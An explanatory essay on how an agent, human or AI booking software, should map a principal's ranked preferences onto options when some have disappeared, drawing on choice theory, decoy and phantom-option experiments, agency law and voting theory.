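# Acting on a principal's preferences when the options they ranked have disappeared

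## What is the problem when the ranked options are gone?

People often say what they want and leave someone else to act on it later, when the options may have changed. A traveller ranks three hotels, and her first choice fills up before her assistant books. A committee ranks its job candidates, and the front-runner takes a post elsewhere. The assistant and the committee's chair then have to work out what the original rankings imply for the options now available.

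Research on the problem is scattered across several fields. Grivet Sébert, Maudet and colleagues note in *Preference Aggregation in the Generalised Unavailable Candidate Model* that voting theorists have traditionally treated the set of candidates as known and fixed in advance. Lu and Boutilier (2010) dropped that assumption in *The Unavailable Candidate Model* and studied choices in which candidates become unavailable after voters have ranked them. Their examples include job applicants who turn down an offer, building designs that prove infeasible and restaurants that turn out to be full. Lawyers face the same problem when they ask what an agent may still do after circumstances change. It also arises for software that makes bookings. Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that Lola books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Seyfferth (2026) describes in *KI-Agent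 Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia* another Booking agent that books flights, hotels and rental cars itself, even through a competitor.

### Ana's hotel

Ana is travelling to a meeting and tells an agent to book her a room. She has looked at three hotels and ranks A over B over C. Three others, D, F and G, were not available when she made her list, and she has never compared them with anything.

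| Hotel | Price | Walk to the meeting | Ana's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | 5 minutes | 1st |
| B | $150 | 15 minutes | 2nd |
| C | $120 | 30 minutes | 3rd |
| D | $200 | 3 minutes | none |
| F | $130 | 12 minutes | none |
| G | $170 | 25 minutes | none |

A *principal* is a person or group for whom someone else, the *agent*, acts. Here Ana is the principal, and the agent is whoever books the room, whether a colleague, a travel agency or a program. Both terms come from law. The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the American Law Institute's codified summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which, by agreement between them, the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. AI developers have borrowed the term "principal". Anthropic uses it for the parties its model Claude serves: the company itself, the businesses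 that build on the model, and the end users. But philosophers and economists often use "agent" for the one who has the preferences, which here is Ana.

The *choice set* is the set of options open to the agent at a given moment. It was A, B and C when Ana made her list, but it may be B and C, or D, F and G, by the time the agent acts. *Elicitation* means finding out a principal's preferences, either by asking or by observing what they choose. Ana's list came from asking, and her past bookings would be another source.

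A *ranking* puts options in order of preference. It compares every pair on the list, and the comparisons are consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C. Real preferences need not be so complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* gives the example of someone choosing among five objects. If she knows she likes one better than all the rest, she doesn't need to rank the other four. Once the top option is gone, an agent working from an old list has to rely on the lower places, which the principal had the least reason to think about.

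The simplest way to use such a list is the *deletion rule*, which is to cross out the missing options and take the highest-ranked one that remains. Lu and Boutilier call this a "ranking policy" and define it as a function from the set of available options to the highest-ranked member, or to a null result if the set is empty. Its main advantage is that one list covers every combination of available options. Three hotels can be available in seven combinations, and ten hotels in 1,023. Anyone can follow the rule, and a hiring committee can agree on it before making the first offer.

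### What a ranking leaves out

A *utility function* gives each option a numerical score, higher for options the principal prefers. Ana's ranking fits the scores 10, 9 and 1 for A, B and C, but it fits 10, 2 and 1 equally well, because a ranking determines only the order of the scores.

On the first set of scores, Ana would be nearly as happy in B as in A and would hate C. On the second, she badly wants A and thinks little of either alternative. To find out which set fits her, the agent would need to ask another kind of question. The standard kind involves a gamble, such as whether she would rather have B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. On the first set of scores, the toss is worth 5.5 on average, so she takes B at 9, but on the second, B is worth only 2, so she takes the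 toss. If A fills up and the first set is right, she loses almost nothing when the agent moves to B. If the second is right, she might well want the agent to wait for a cancellation.

The order also doesn't show where the *acceptability line* falls, the point in a ranking below which the principal would rather have nothing. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, formalize this line by adding a threshold *t*, a whole number from 1 to *m*, to a ranking of *m* options and counting the options in positions 1 to *t* as acceptable. Ana's ranking could therefore mean that she accepts only A, both A and B, or all three options. Their definition assumes that the top option is acceptable, which is reasonable for a hotel Ana has asked for. Brams and Sanver (2009), in *Voting Systems that Combine Approval and Preference*, point out that social choice theorists, who study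 group decisions, do not ask voters where they would draw this line. They treat rankings and approval as fundamentally different kinds of information, since neither can necessarily be derived from the other.

*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) defines the acceptable options as those the chooser prefers to an outside option. For Ana, "nothing" might mean a late train home or a cousin's sofa. Whether a hotel is acceptable therefore also depends on what else she could do that night. If the cousin moves away, C may become acceptable even though Ana's ranking of the hotels has not changed.

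The end of the list need not separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. Ana may have listed every hotel she would accept, listed only her favourite three out of twenty acceptable ones, or ranked whatever the search page showed her, including one where she would never sleep. The same paper on menu choice distinguishes between asking for all the products someone prefers to the outside option and asking for the best of them up to a fixed number. An agent who receives three names without knowing which request produced them cannot tell whether a fourth hotel would be acceptable.

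Asking Ana which hotels she approves of would help, though her answer might depend on how the agent asks. In Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model, a person who sees options one at a time approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything she has already seen. Suppose Ana would accept all three hotels but prefers A to B and B to C. She approves only A if she sees it first, but all three if she sees C, then B, then A. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou base this assumption on earlier studies of how people judge things in sequence, and it may not describe Ana. Still, it is a reason to treat her approvals as evidence of which hotels she would accept, rather than as a complete list.

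### Five cases

**Only A is full.** B and C still have rooms at the old prices, and Ana's circumstances are the same. The deletion rule returns B. Ana would have chosen B too if she finds it acceptable and still prefers it to C. Both conditions are assumptions, but modest ones.

**A is full and a new hotel, F, has appeared.** F is both cheaper and closer than B, but the deletion rule still returns B because it can only remove options from the list, not add them. F may also prompt wishes that Ana did not have when she made her list. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how AI agents work with users on shopping and travel, calls these "triggered" preferences. In its example, a buyer of running shoes wants carbon-fibre plates after the agent mentions a shoe that has one. The buyer had never heard of them before, so no question about an earlier list could have revealed this preference.

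**All three are gone, and only D, F and G remain.** The deletion rule now returns nothing, so to choose a hotel the agent has to guess why Ana ranked them as she did. Her ranking runs from the shortest walk to the longest, although the nearer hotels cost more. She may want the shortest walk, in which case D is the best of the three. Perhaps she weighs walking time against price and would find $200 too much, or perhaps she chose A for its breakfast, regardless of distance or price.

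**A is gone for a reason that changes what Ana wants.** Her meeting has moved to the other side of town, and the organisers have given up the rooms they were holding at A. B and C are still available, as they are when A is merely full, so the deletion rule again returns B. But Ana's walking times are to the old venue. An agent cannot tell the two situations apart from the remaining options alone, and has to find out why A disappeared. The change may even end the agent's legal power to book. Under the American Law Institute's text, authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer assent.

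Ana is travelling with two colleagues who will share her hotel. All three ranked the hotels, and a *voting rule* combined their lists into "A over B over C". A voting rule is a procedure that turns several people's rankings into one choice or one ranking. The Institute's text allows two or more people to appoint one agent as coprincipals. When A fills up, their agent can either cross A off the group's list or cross it off each person's list and apply the voting rule again. These two procedures may select different hotels.

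The acceptability line causes more trouble in a group, since each member has their own. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (2014) opens with 100 people voting on two proposals, *a* and *b*. 25 people approve of *a* only, 35 approve of both but prefer *b*, and 40 disapprove of both but prefer *b*. So 75 prefer *b* to *a*, but 60 approve of *a* and only 35 approve of *b*. An agent who knew only the group's ranking would carry out *b*, which 65 members disapprove of.

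### How to map, and when to ask

In all five cases the agent must work out which of the present options Ana (or the group) would choose, given what she said about the old ones. This is the problem of mapping old preferences on to new options. The agent must also decide whether its answer is good enough to act on or whether it must go back to her.

The second question is partly about confidence and partly about *authority*, meaning what the agent may do without asking. An agent may be quite sure that Ana would enjoy D and still have no permission to spend $200 of her employer's money. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act that way. This leaves some room for means the principal didn't state. In an example from an Open Casebook law textbook, a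 customer who tells a mechanic to fix the brakes authorizes the mechanic to choose a socket wrench, but not to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Booking B when Ana asked for A falls somewhere between these two cases.

Neither of two simple policies solves this problem. The first is to choose the available option most similar to the lost one, but the most similar option depends on what is compared. Among D, F and G, G is closest to A in price, with a $10 difference, and D is closest in walking time, with a 2-minute difference. The agent can't apply the policy without knowing how many dollars a minute is worth to Ana, which it did not know to begin with. The policy also ignores the acceptability line, so it may select a hotel that she would refuse. Once the meeting has moved, it selects a hotel similar to one she no longer wants. If the agent follows the policy without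 telling Ana that A was full, which can be called *silent substitution*, she loses the chance to correct the choice.

The other policy is to ask every time, but Ana handed over the task to save herself the trouble. She may also be on a plane, and the last room at B may be taken while the agent waits for her reply. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI agents that operate a phone, covers both the error of asking needlessly and the error of failing to ask. Suppose a user tells the agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. Her past reservations show which restaurant she means, so asking about it wastes her time, but the agent does need to ask her for the hour and party size, which are specific to this booking. In *iPrefBench*, when a preferred option is unavailable, the agent should notice this, tell the user, and then follow her preference among the alternatives,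 or stop if she would accept none of them.

Sometimes asking Ana will not settle the matter, even when she has time to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that a little reflection would close in only one way, gaps that she could close in several ways, and gaps that she cannot close because the options differ in ways she cannot weigh against each other. If Ana has never thought about F but would see at once that she likes it better than B, a message to her is worth sending. If she cannot decide between D and F herself, her reply will not tell the agent which to choose.

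An agent also has options between asking and keeping quiet. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents differ in handling everyday tasks, sorts responses to missing information into several kinds. An agent can ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead and flag what it has assumed, or go ahead and treat the assumption as fact. It can also leave out the part that depended on the missing information, without explanation. For Ana, going ahead while asking might mean reserving a refundable room at B and messaging her that A is full. If B gives no refunds, the agent would be spending $150 of her money before she has answered.

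## When is it enough to take the next option on the list?

When hotel A fills up and B and C still have rooms, the deletion rule picks B. Whether Ana would pick B too depends on how her choices from different sets fit together. *Contraction consistency* is the condition that if a person chooses an option from a set, she also chooses it from any smaller set that still contains it. Write c(S) for whatever she chooses from a set S, and let T be a smaller set inside S. Then:

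if x is in c(S) and x is in T, then x is in c(T).

The economist Amartya Sen called this property alpha. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, call it Chernoff's condition and state it in reverse. Someone who picks x and rejects y in a small set does not pick y in a larger set that contains both. The two versions are equivalent as long as she always picks something.

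On its own, the condition concerns only the option Ana chose. If she would take A when all three hotels are available, the condition implies that she would still take A when C closes. It doesn't imply anything about what she would take when A closes, which is the case the agent faces.

Suppose Ana's ranking is complete, and "B above C" means that she would take B if those two were the only hotels. Some hotels vanish, and x is the highest-ranked one left. If Ana chose any other remaining hotel, y, contraction consistency would require her to choose y from the pair x and y as well, since that pair is a smaller set containing y. But the ranking has x above y, so she would take x from the pair. She therefore can't choose y, so if she takes any hotel, she takes x, which is the one the deletion rule returns.

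This proof assumes that her preferences between pairs are the same when the agent acts as when she wrote the list. It also assumes that she would accept something, and that the other options available don't affect how she compares two hotels. These assumptions are plausible when A has simply sold out, but they are false in some well-known cases.

### What a diner learns from the menu

The best-known case, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell, comes from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A restaurant's menu lists steak and fish, and a customer orders fish. The waiter returns and says the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, which were mistakenly left off the menu. The customer changes his order to steak.

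A diner chooses steak from a menu of steak, fish, snails and frog's legs, but chooses fish when the menu has only steak and fish. This violates contraction consistency, but he has a good reason for it. He wants steak only if the kitchen knows how to cook it, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs.

Suppose a customer prefers steak to fish only if the kitchen seems good. A waiter offers him steak, fish, snails and frog's legs. He takes the last two as evidence of a good kitchen, orders steak and steps outside, leaving a friend at the table. The waiter returns to say that only steak and fish are available. If the kitchen has sold out of snails and frog's legs, the fact that it cooks them is still evidence that it is good, and the friend should let the order stand. If the waiter had been reading from another restaurant's menu, that evidence is gone, and the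 customer would want fish.

A comment in the forum discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives* proposes a weaker condition, that a third option should not affect the choice between two others if the chooser has already considered all three. This fits the sold-out kitchen, because Ana had seen A, B and C when she ranked them. The condition doesn't help when an option's disappearance provides new information, as it does when the waiter had the wrong menu.

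*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) added a similar case. A man invites a woman to coffee a few hours after meeting her, and she accepts rather than go home. He then says they could also smoke marijuana together, and she goes home. If he withdrew the second offer, she would presumably still go home because of what she had learned about him.

### The last apple and the largest slice

Some choices depend on what else is available, even when the chooser learns nothing from it. In one of Sen's examples, a party guest is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He takes a pear because he thinks it rude to take the only apple. If there were two apples, he would take one.

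*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) mentions another of Sen's examples, a modest person who takes a piece of cake only if it isn't the largest available. Suppose there is a large, a medium and a small piece, and he wants the medium one. If someone else takes the large piece, the medium piece becomes the largest, so he now wants the small one. A friend he had asked to fetch "the medium piece" would bring the wrong one. The deletion rule wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the guest's original first choice is still on the plate.

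Fairness can also change which of the remaining options is best. In a second example from Luce and Raiffa, an arbitrator settles a dispute by comparing how far each party falls short of its best possible result. If some settlements become unavailable, the old one may give one party its best remaining result while the other still falls as far short as before. The arbitrator then chooses a different settlement, even though the old one is still available.

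Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish menus that carry information, as in the restaurant, from criteria that refer to the menu itself, as with the cake. For an agent, the difference matters when an option disappears. The diner still orders steak after the snails sell out, because he still knows what the menu taught him about the kitchen. The modest guest applies his rule to whatever is on the plate now, so his choice can change when a piece is taken.

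Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without also looking at the person's objectives, values or norms. Someone who prefers apple pie to brownies, but takes the brownies once crème caramel is also on offer, looks confused. He may be confused, or he may have switched because he thinks a kitchen that makes crème caramel employs a proper pastry cook.

### When the hotel goes with a flight

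People also want some options only in combination with others. Suppose Ana ranked the hotels expecting to land at six in the evening, and C, a long walk from the meeting, is next to the airport. Her scores for each hotel and flight together might be these:

| Hotel | Landing at 6 p.m. | Landing at 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 |

The airline cancels Ana's evening flight and moves her to the later one. All three hotels still have rooms and the deletion rule returns A, but Ana now wants C. An agent that checks only whether the hotels are available has no reason to reconsider, since none has disappeared. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a simpler case in which something outside the options changes the choice. A customer prefers cold salad to hot soup in warm weather, and the reverse in cold weather.

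An agent can safely follow Ana's ranking of hotels by itself if the order is the same for every flight she might take. Otherwise, it needs to know which flight she had in mind. Losing a hotel can also remove her reason for choosing a flight. Ana may have chosen a late flight home only because hotel A lets guests keep their rooms until evening, so an agent that moves her to hotel B also needs to reconsider the flight.

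### Describing the options more fully

One reply to all these examples is that they describe the options badly. The diner was choosing among fish, steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful one. The modest guest objected to taking the largest piece on the plate, not to the medium piece itself. When the options are described this way, neither person's choices are inconsistent.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this reply precise. They redescribe each option x by pairing it with the class of menus from which taking x amounts to the same thing for this person. For the guest at the party, a tray with two apples and a tray with five might belong to the same class, while a tray with only one apple belongs to another. They prove that the redescribed choices satisfy contraction consistency whenever the original choices do. The redescribed choices can also satisfy it when the original ones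 do not.

The difficulty is deciding which menus belong together. One way to avoid this is to include the whole menu in the description of every option, so that "an apple from one apple and ten pears" and "an apple from two apples and ten pears" count as different things. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no one can then violate contraction consistency, because no option ever appears on two menus. But this would be useless to an agent. Ana would have ranked "A when B and C are free", "B when A and C are free" and so on, and once any hotel filled up, her list would contain nothing she could still book.

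An agent that works from bare names makes the opposite mistake. It treats B as the same option whatever else has changed, which is the deletion rule. To do better, it has to know which changes matter to Ana, and three names on a list don't contain that information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach the same conclusion about economists, who can redescribe the options only if they already know what the chooser cares about. Even then, an observer can't be sure they have thought of everything.

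They also discuss a simpler fix from the economists Bossert and Suzumura, who cross out whatever a social norm forbids and then expect choices among the remaining options to be consistent. An agent could do this with a firm rule, such as a limit on what Ana's employer will pay. It works less well for rules that people sometimes break. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one in five years. He might take the last mango from the tray, though he would have left the last pear.

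### Decoys

The diner and the guest could both explain their choices. In experiments, people's choices also change with the options available, in ways that are harder to explain.

In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto showed that adding an inferior option can make people more likely to choose one of the original two, which researchers call the attraction effect or decoy effect. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009) include a beer study in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore*. One beer costs $6.50 and has a quality rating of 74, and another costs $4.40 and has a rating of 63. The decoy costs $6.50 and has a rating of 71. Nobody has a reason to buy it, since the first beer is better at the same price, but adding it can make people more likely to choose the first beer.

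Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* gives an example by the psychologist Dan Ariely in which an option is removed. People choosing among three magazine subscriptions split 84% to 16% between two of them, and nobody chose the third. When Ariely removed the third, the split became 32% to 68%. Under contraction consistency, removing an option that nobody chooses should change nothing.

Later researchers have had mixed success in finding the effect. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued that it depends on stylized descriptions and questioned its practical importance. They found no effect when they showed people pictures of fruit with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. In *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* (2025), Ibarra and Suri also found no effect when they tried to replicate a visual task from a study of rhesus macaques.

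In the largest recent test, the attraction effect appeared in 23 of 24 conditions. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had reviewers accept their design before they collected data from 2,293 people in the United States. The conditions varied in whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, how the page was laid out and the order of the options. On average, people chose the option that the decoy favoured about 1.5 times as often as its competitor. For three products with newly invented ratings (apartments, laptops and cars), the effect was significant in only 11 of the 24 conditions, though splitting the data also left fewer choices in each condition.

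Hasan and colleagues used only ratings in tables and graphs, so their result doesn't contradict the failures with pictures of fruit. Hotel listings show prices and review scores, which makes them more like those tables. But the study's decoys stayed available throughout, and the agent's problem begins when an option disappears.

### Losing an option after considering it

*Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives* (Farquhar and Pratkanis, 1993) defines a *phantom alternative* as an option that looks real but is unavailable when the decision is made. In the usual experiment, people see three options, learn that one is unavailable and choose between the other two. According to Hedgcock and colleagues, studies by Pratkanis and Farquhar and by Highhouse found that a phantom makes people more likely to choose the option most like it.

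Their own experiments compare a group told at the start that the third option was unavailable with a group that chose from all three, then learned that the third was gone and chose again. In the pilot study, 113 students read about three unnamed presidential candidates with ratings for economic and international policy. The table shows the share of each group that ended up with the option most similar to the missing one.

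| Study | Participants | Options | Missing from the start | Lost after consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 113 | Candidates | 19% | 39% |
| 1 | 61 | Beer, with an inferior decoy | 68% | 87% |
| 1, repeated | 61 | Beer, with a better and dearer decoy | 61% | 87% |
| 2 | 48 | Health plans, cruises, housing, cars | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 118 | Candidates | 39% | 58% |
| 4 | 109 | Beer, with a cheaper decoy | 45% | 64% |

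In the third study, some participants only thought about their preferences, without choosing, before the option vanished. Of these, 54% ended up with the similar option, compared with 60% of those who had made a choice. The difference was not significant, so considering an option seems to be enough.

In the fourth study, Hedgcock and colleagues looked for the cause. People who lost the option of a good-quality beer later rated quality as more important than price, while people who knew from the start that it was unavailable rated the two about equally. The researchers infer that thinking about the lost beer led people to give quality more weight. But they asked about importance after the final choice, so some people could have been justifying what they had chosen.

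Given these results, an agent should be wary of always picking the most similar hotel. In the pilot, 72% of the second group chose the candidate who then became unavailable. Of those, 54% switched to the similar candidate and 46% to the other one. The participants were students making hypothetical choices, and they only imagined the week between their two decisions.

Boland, Brucks and Nielsen tested the deletion rule more directly in *The attribute carryover effect* (2012), with three experiments on whether people who have named a second choice take it when the first is gone. They found that people whose preferences among features were weak often rejected their own second choice. According to a journal press release, *When the first choice isn't available* (2011), up to 60% may do so.

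In one example, a man wants an extra-fine felt-tip pen and finds two, one blue and one black. He doesn't care much about colour, but he has to decide somehow, so he chooses the blue one. At the checkout he learns that it is out of stock. The next option on his list is the black felt-tip, but he buys a blue ballpoint instead. He had used colour to decide between the last two pens, and he kept using it when he had to choose again. This effect was strongest when people had first narrowed their options to two.

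Losing an option can also change whether people find the remaining ones acceptable. In *Responding to Missed Opportunities* (Zhang and Urminsky, 2024), 1,751 people each made 16 choices among household goods. When the unavailable option resembled an available one, people liked the available one more relative to its competitor. But when the unavailable option was much better than what remained, they were less likely to buy anything. An agent that correctly believes Ana ranks B above C could therefore still be wrong to assume she would book either.

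In *Consumer Response to Stockouts*, Fitzsimons (2000) reports four laboratory experiments on how shoppers react to losing an option. Their reactions depended largely on how committed they were to the missing product and on how its absence affected the difficulty of choosing. More committed shoppers reacted more negatively. Someone strongly committed to A may therefore be unhappy with a replacement she ranked second.

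### A preference or a bias?

Suppose Ana would choose C if she knew from the start that A was full, but B if she found out only after picking A. The agent has to decide whether to give any extra weight to her choice of B.

The decoy effect is arguably a bias. In the pilot study, the two groups read about the same candidates, but the timing of one piece of news moved 20% of them from one candidate to the other. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the decoy had more effect when it was next to the option it favoured. People wouldn't say they rented an apartment because it was listed beside a worse one.

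On the other hand, people may learn what they want by comparing options. In *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, Shen and Liu (2016) had people choose with or without a decoy, then offered them a new set with a tempting middle option. Those who had seen the decoy and chosen the option it favoured were less likely to choose the middle option later. Shen and Liu suggest that the decoy had helped them learn which features they cared about. The beer drinkers who came to care more about quality may also have learned something about what they wanted.

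A reasonable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether Ana would still stand by the shift if she knew what caused it. The diner would, because snails on the menu are evidence about the kitchen. Ana would not stand by a shift caused by a listing's position on the screen. The man with the blue ballpoint is harder to classify, but he originally wanted a felt tip, and by that standard the black one would have served him almost as well.

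None of this gives the agent much reason to overrule Ana's list. The experiments show how many people in a group shift, but not which ones, and the theories offer conflicting explanations for the shift. *The Impact of Phantom Decoys on Choices and Perceptions* reports that none of these theories accounts well for its results, partly because they leave out whether people know that the phantom is unavailable. If A beat B only on some minor feature, the agent should be less sure of B, but it still has no better candidate.

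### Why did the option disappear?

Before taking the next option, an agent can ask whether the reason for the disappearance bears on the options that remain. For Ana's hotels the answers might run as follows:

| Why A is gone | What it means for B and C | Take B? |
|---|---|---|
| Other guests booked the last rooms | Nothing | Yes, if she finds B acceptable |
| Inspectors closed A over a water supply that B shares | B may be unsafe | No |
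| A trade fair has filled the town | B may cost more than $150 | Only after checking the price |
| The meeting has moved across town | Ana's walking times are wrong | Not on the strength of this list |

The reason options disappeared can matter even when the first choice is still available. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a case from Gaertner and Xu in which a man reads the official newspaper while several others are on sale. The government then bans all the others except one that is fairly friendly to it, and he stops reading newspapers in protest. An agent who kept buying him the official paper would be following his ranking but going against what he now wants.

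The agent should also check whether the principal picked an option for its place among the others, because knowing why an option disappeared won't always show whether the principal's choice would change. The modest guest's choice changed even though the other guest had an innocent reason for taking the large piece of cake. Similarly, a traveller who always books the second-cheapest hotel needs a different one whenever the cheapest fills up, whatever the reason.

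Often the agent sees only a notice that no rooms are available. Hedgcock and colleagues deliberately gave their participants neutral explanations for an option's disappearance, and they warn that people may guess at favourable reasons when a product sells out and unfavourable ones when a candidate abandons a race. The agent may not have to guess, because it can call A's front desk without waking Ana and ask whether the hotel is full or closed.

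## What should happen when a group's chosen option withdraws?

The agent for Ana and her colleagues could either cross a full hotel off the group's result, or cross it off each person's ranking (their ballot) and count again. The two methods can lead to different choices, as a simple election shows.

Suppose a board of five chooses among options a, b and c by the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each ballot that ranks it first, one for each that ranks it second and none for last place. Three members rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Option b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 2 for c. Then c withdraws. If the agent crosses c off the result, b still wins. If it crosses c off each ballot and counts again, a beats b by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind and the missing option came last.

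The same thing can happen when the winner withdraws. Suppose three members rank a, c, b and two rank b, a, c. Then a has 8 points, b has 4 and c has 3, so the board's result is a, b, c. If a withdraws, an agent working from that result takes b. But three of the five members prefer c to b, so a recount of their ballots without a elects c.

This happens because removing an option can narrow the points gap between two others. In the first example, two members placed c between b and a, so each gave b two more points than a. Without c, each gives b only one more.

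### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, that rules out this kind of effect. It requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. The Borda count fails this condition even when every option stays. If the two members in the first example had ranked b, a, c instead of b, c, a, then a would have beaten b by 8 points to 7, even though no member would have changed their preference between a and b.

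Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no procedure can meet this condition along with four others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists them: the procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings, always produce a group ranking (possibly with ties), put one option above another whenever everyone does, and not always follow one person's ranking.

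Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies independence but may not produce a ranking. If three people rank abc, bca and cab, two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c and two prefer c to a. An agent told to take the group's next choice would cycle through the options without settling on one.

Arrow's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, compares different sets of ballots over the same options, whereas a withdrawal shortens the list of options and leaves the ballots unchanged. *In Elections, Irrelevant Alternatives Provide Relevant Data* (Darlington, 2017) uses the same name for a test that fits withdrawals better. A voting rule fails this test if a recount after a loser drops out could change the winner.

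### Can a voting rule be immune to withdrawals?

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) showed in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* that hardly any rule can pass such a test. They consider elections with at least three candidates, in which voters may rank the candidates in any order without ties. The rule must pick a single winner using only the voters' rankings of the candidates who are running.

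They then require *unanimity*, which means that a candidate whom every voter ranks first must win, and *candidate stability*, which means that when everyone is running, no loser can change the winner by withdrawing. Only a dictatorial rule satisfies both. Under such a rule, one voter's favourite always wins, whether all the candidates run or one has withdrawn.

The 1998 draft by Dutta and colleagues includes an example with three voters who rank abc, bca and cab. They vote first on a against b, and then on the winner against c. The first voter likes a best but knows that a would lose to c in the second vote, so she votes for b, which goes on to beat c. If c withdraws, the only vote is between a and b, and a wins. A candidate c who preferred a to b would therefore have a reason to withdraw, since she could not win anyway.

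Politicians do withdraw to help other candidates. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) mentions the 2017 French presidential election, in which François Bayrou withdrew to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round, and Yannick Jadot withdrew to help Benoît Hamon, who failed to reach it. The theorem doesn't depend on motives, so it applies equally to a losing hotel that fills up by chance.

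The theorem has an exception. According to Cechlárová and Schlotter, non-dictatorial rules can satisfy both requirements if some of the candidates also vote and every candidate ranks herself first. A board that elects its chair from among its own members is in this position.

An agent can also avoid the problem by keeping the announced winner when a loser withdraws after the count, so that the withdrawal can't change the outcome. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the announced result still reflects how voters ranked the departed candidate. Darlington considers this reply and rejects it as a defence of voting rules, since his test is meant to judge rules without such a clause. But an agent needs a procedure, and a group can adopt the clause as part of one.

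Some rules limit the damage when the missing option closely resembles another. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study *clones*, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other, though not necessarily in the same order. Their example has four candidates, of whom a1 and a2 are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
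| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Under *plurality*, the candidate with the most first places wins. That is b, with four, but without a2, a1 has five and wins. The *single transferable vote* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choices. It elects a1 whether or not a2 is running.

Rules of the second type are *independent of clones*. Removing one clone never changes whether some member of its group wins. If a1 wins and then withdraws, a recount by the single transferable vote elects a2. The agent would be choosing the option most similar to the lost one, but it would judge similarity from the voters' rankings and wouldn't have to guess whether price matters more than distance.

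The Schulze method is another clone-independent rule. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) reports that more than 200 organisations use it, including the Debian software project. Removing an option from outside the *top cycle* also doesn't change the winner. The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group in head-to-head votes.

### Preparing a list in advance

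Lu and Boutilier's unavailable candidate model can help a hiring committee settle its order of offers before it knows who will accept. A *policy* in this model specifies which option to choose from every set that might turn out to be available. An *availability distribution* gives the probability of each set. In the simplest version, each of m options is missing with the same probability p, independently of the others, so a particular set of k available options has probability

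p^(m − k) × (1 − p)^k.

A voter disagrees with a choice if she would have preferred another available option. To score a policy, Lu and Boutilier count the voters who disagree with its choice from each possible set of available options, multiply by the probability of that set and add up the results. This gives the *expected disagreements*. The best policy is to hold a new plurality count among the available options because, by definition, the fewest voters disagree with the option that has the most first places. Nobody has to vote again, since the agent can read the voters' favourites off the old ballots.

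The deletion rule can do worse. Suppose three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab, and each option is independently available half the time. The eight possible sets of available options, including the empty one, are then equally likely.

| Available | Choice under the ranking abc | Voters who disagree | Choice under a new count | Voters who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | 2 | a (after a three-way tie) | 2 |
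| a, b | a | 1 | a | 1 |
| a, c | a | 2 | c | 1 |
| b, c | b | 1 | b | 1 |
| One or none | That option, or nothing | 0 | That option, or nothing | 0 |

The ranking abc has 6/8, or 0.75, expected disagreements, and the new count has 5/8, or 0.625. No other ranking does better than abc, because these voters' majority preferences form a cycle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them. The difference is small, though, because the two policies differ only when b alone is missing. If each option is missing 10% of the time, this happens 8.1% of the time, and one more voter then disagrees with the ranking's choice than with the new count's.

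A committee might accept that drawback because a ranking is simple and shows members the order of the candidates in advance. Sometimes the rules require a ranking. For example, hospitals that recruit through the National Resident Matching Program in the United States must submit a ranking of applicants, which a committee often draws up.

The best ranking depends on how often options go missing. If they never do, only the top place matters, and it should go to the plurality winner. If nearly all of them go missing, the best ranking is a *Kemeny ranking*, which contradicts as few of the ballots' pairwise preferences as possible. For the three ballots above, abc contradicts four of the nine pairwise preferences, and no ranking contradicts fewer.

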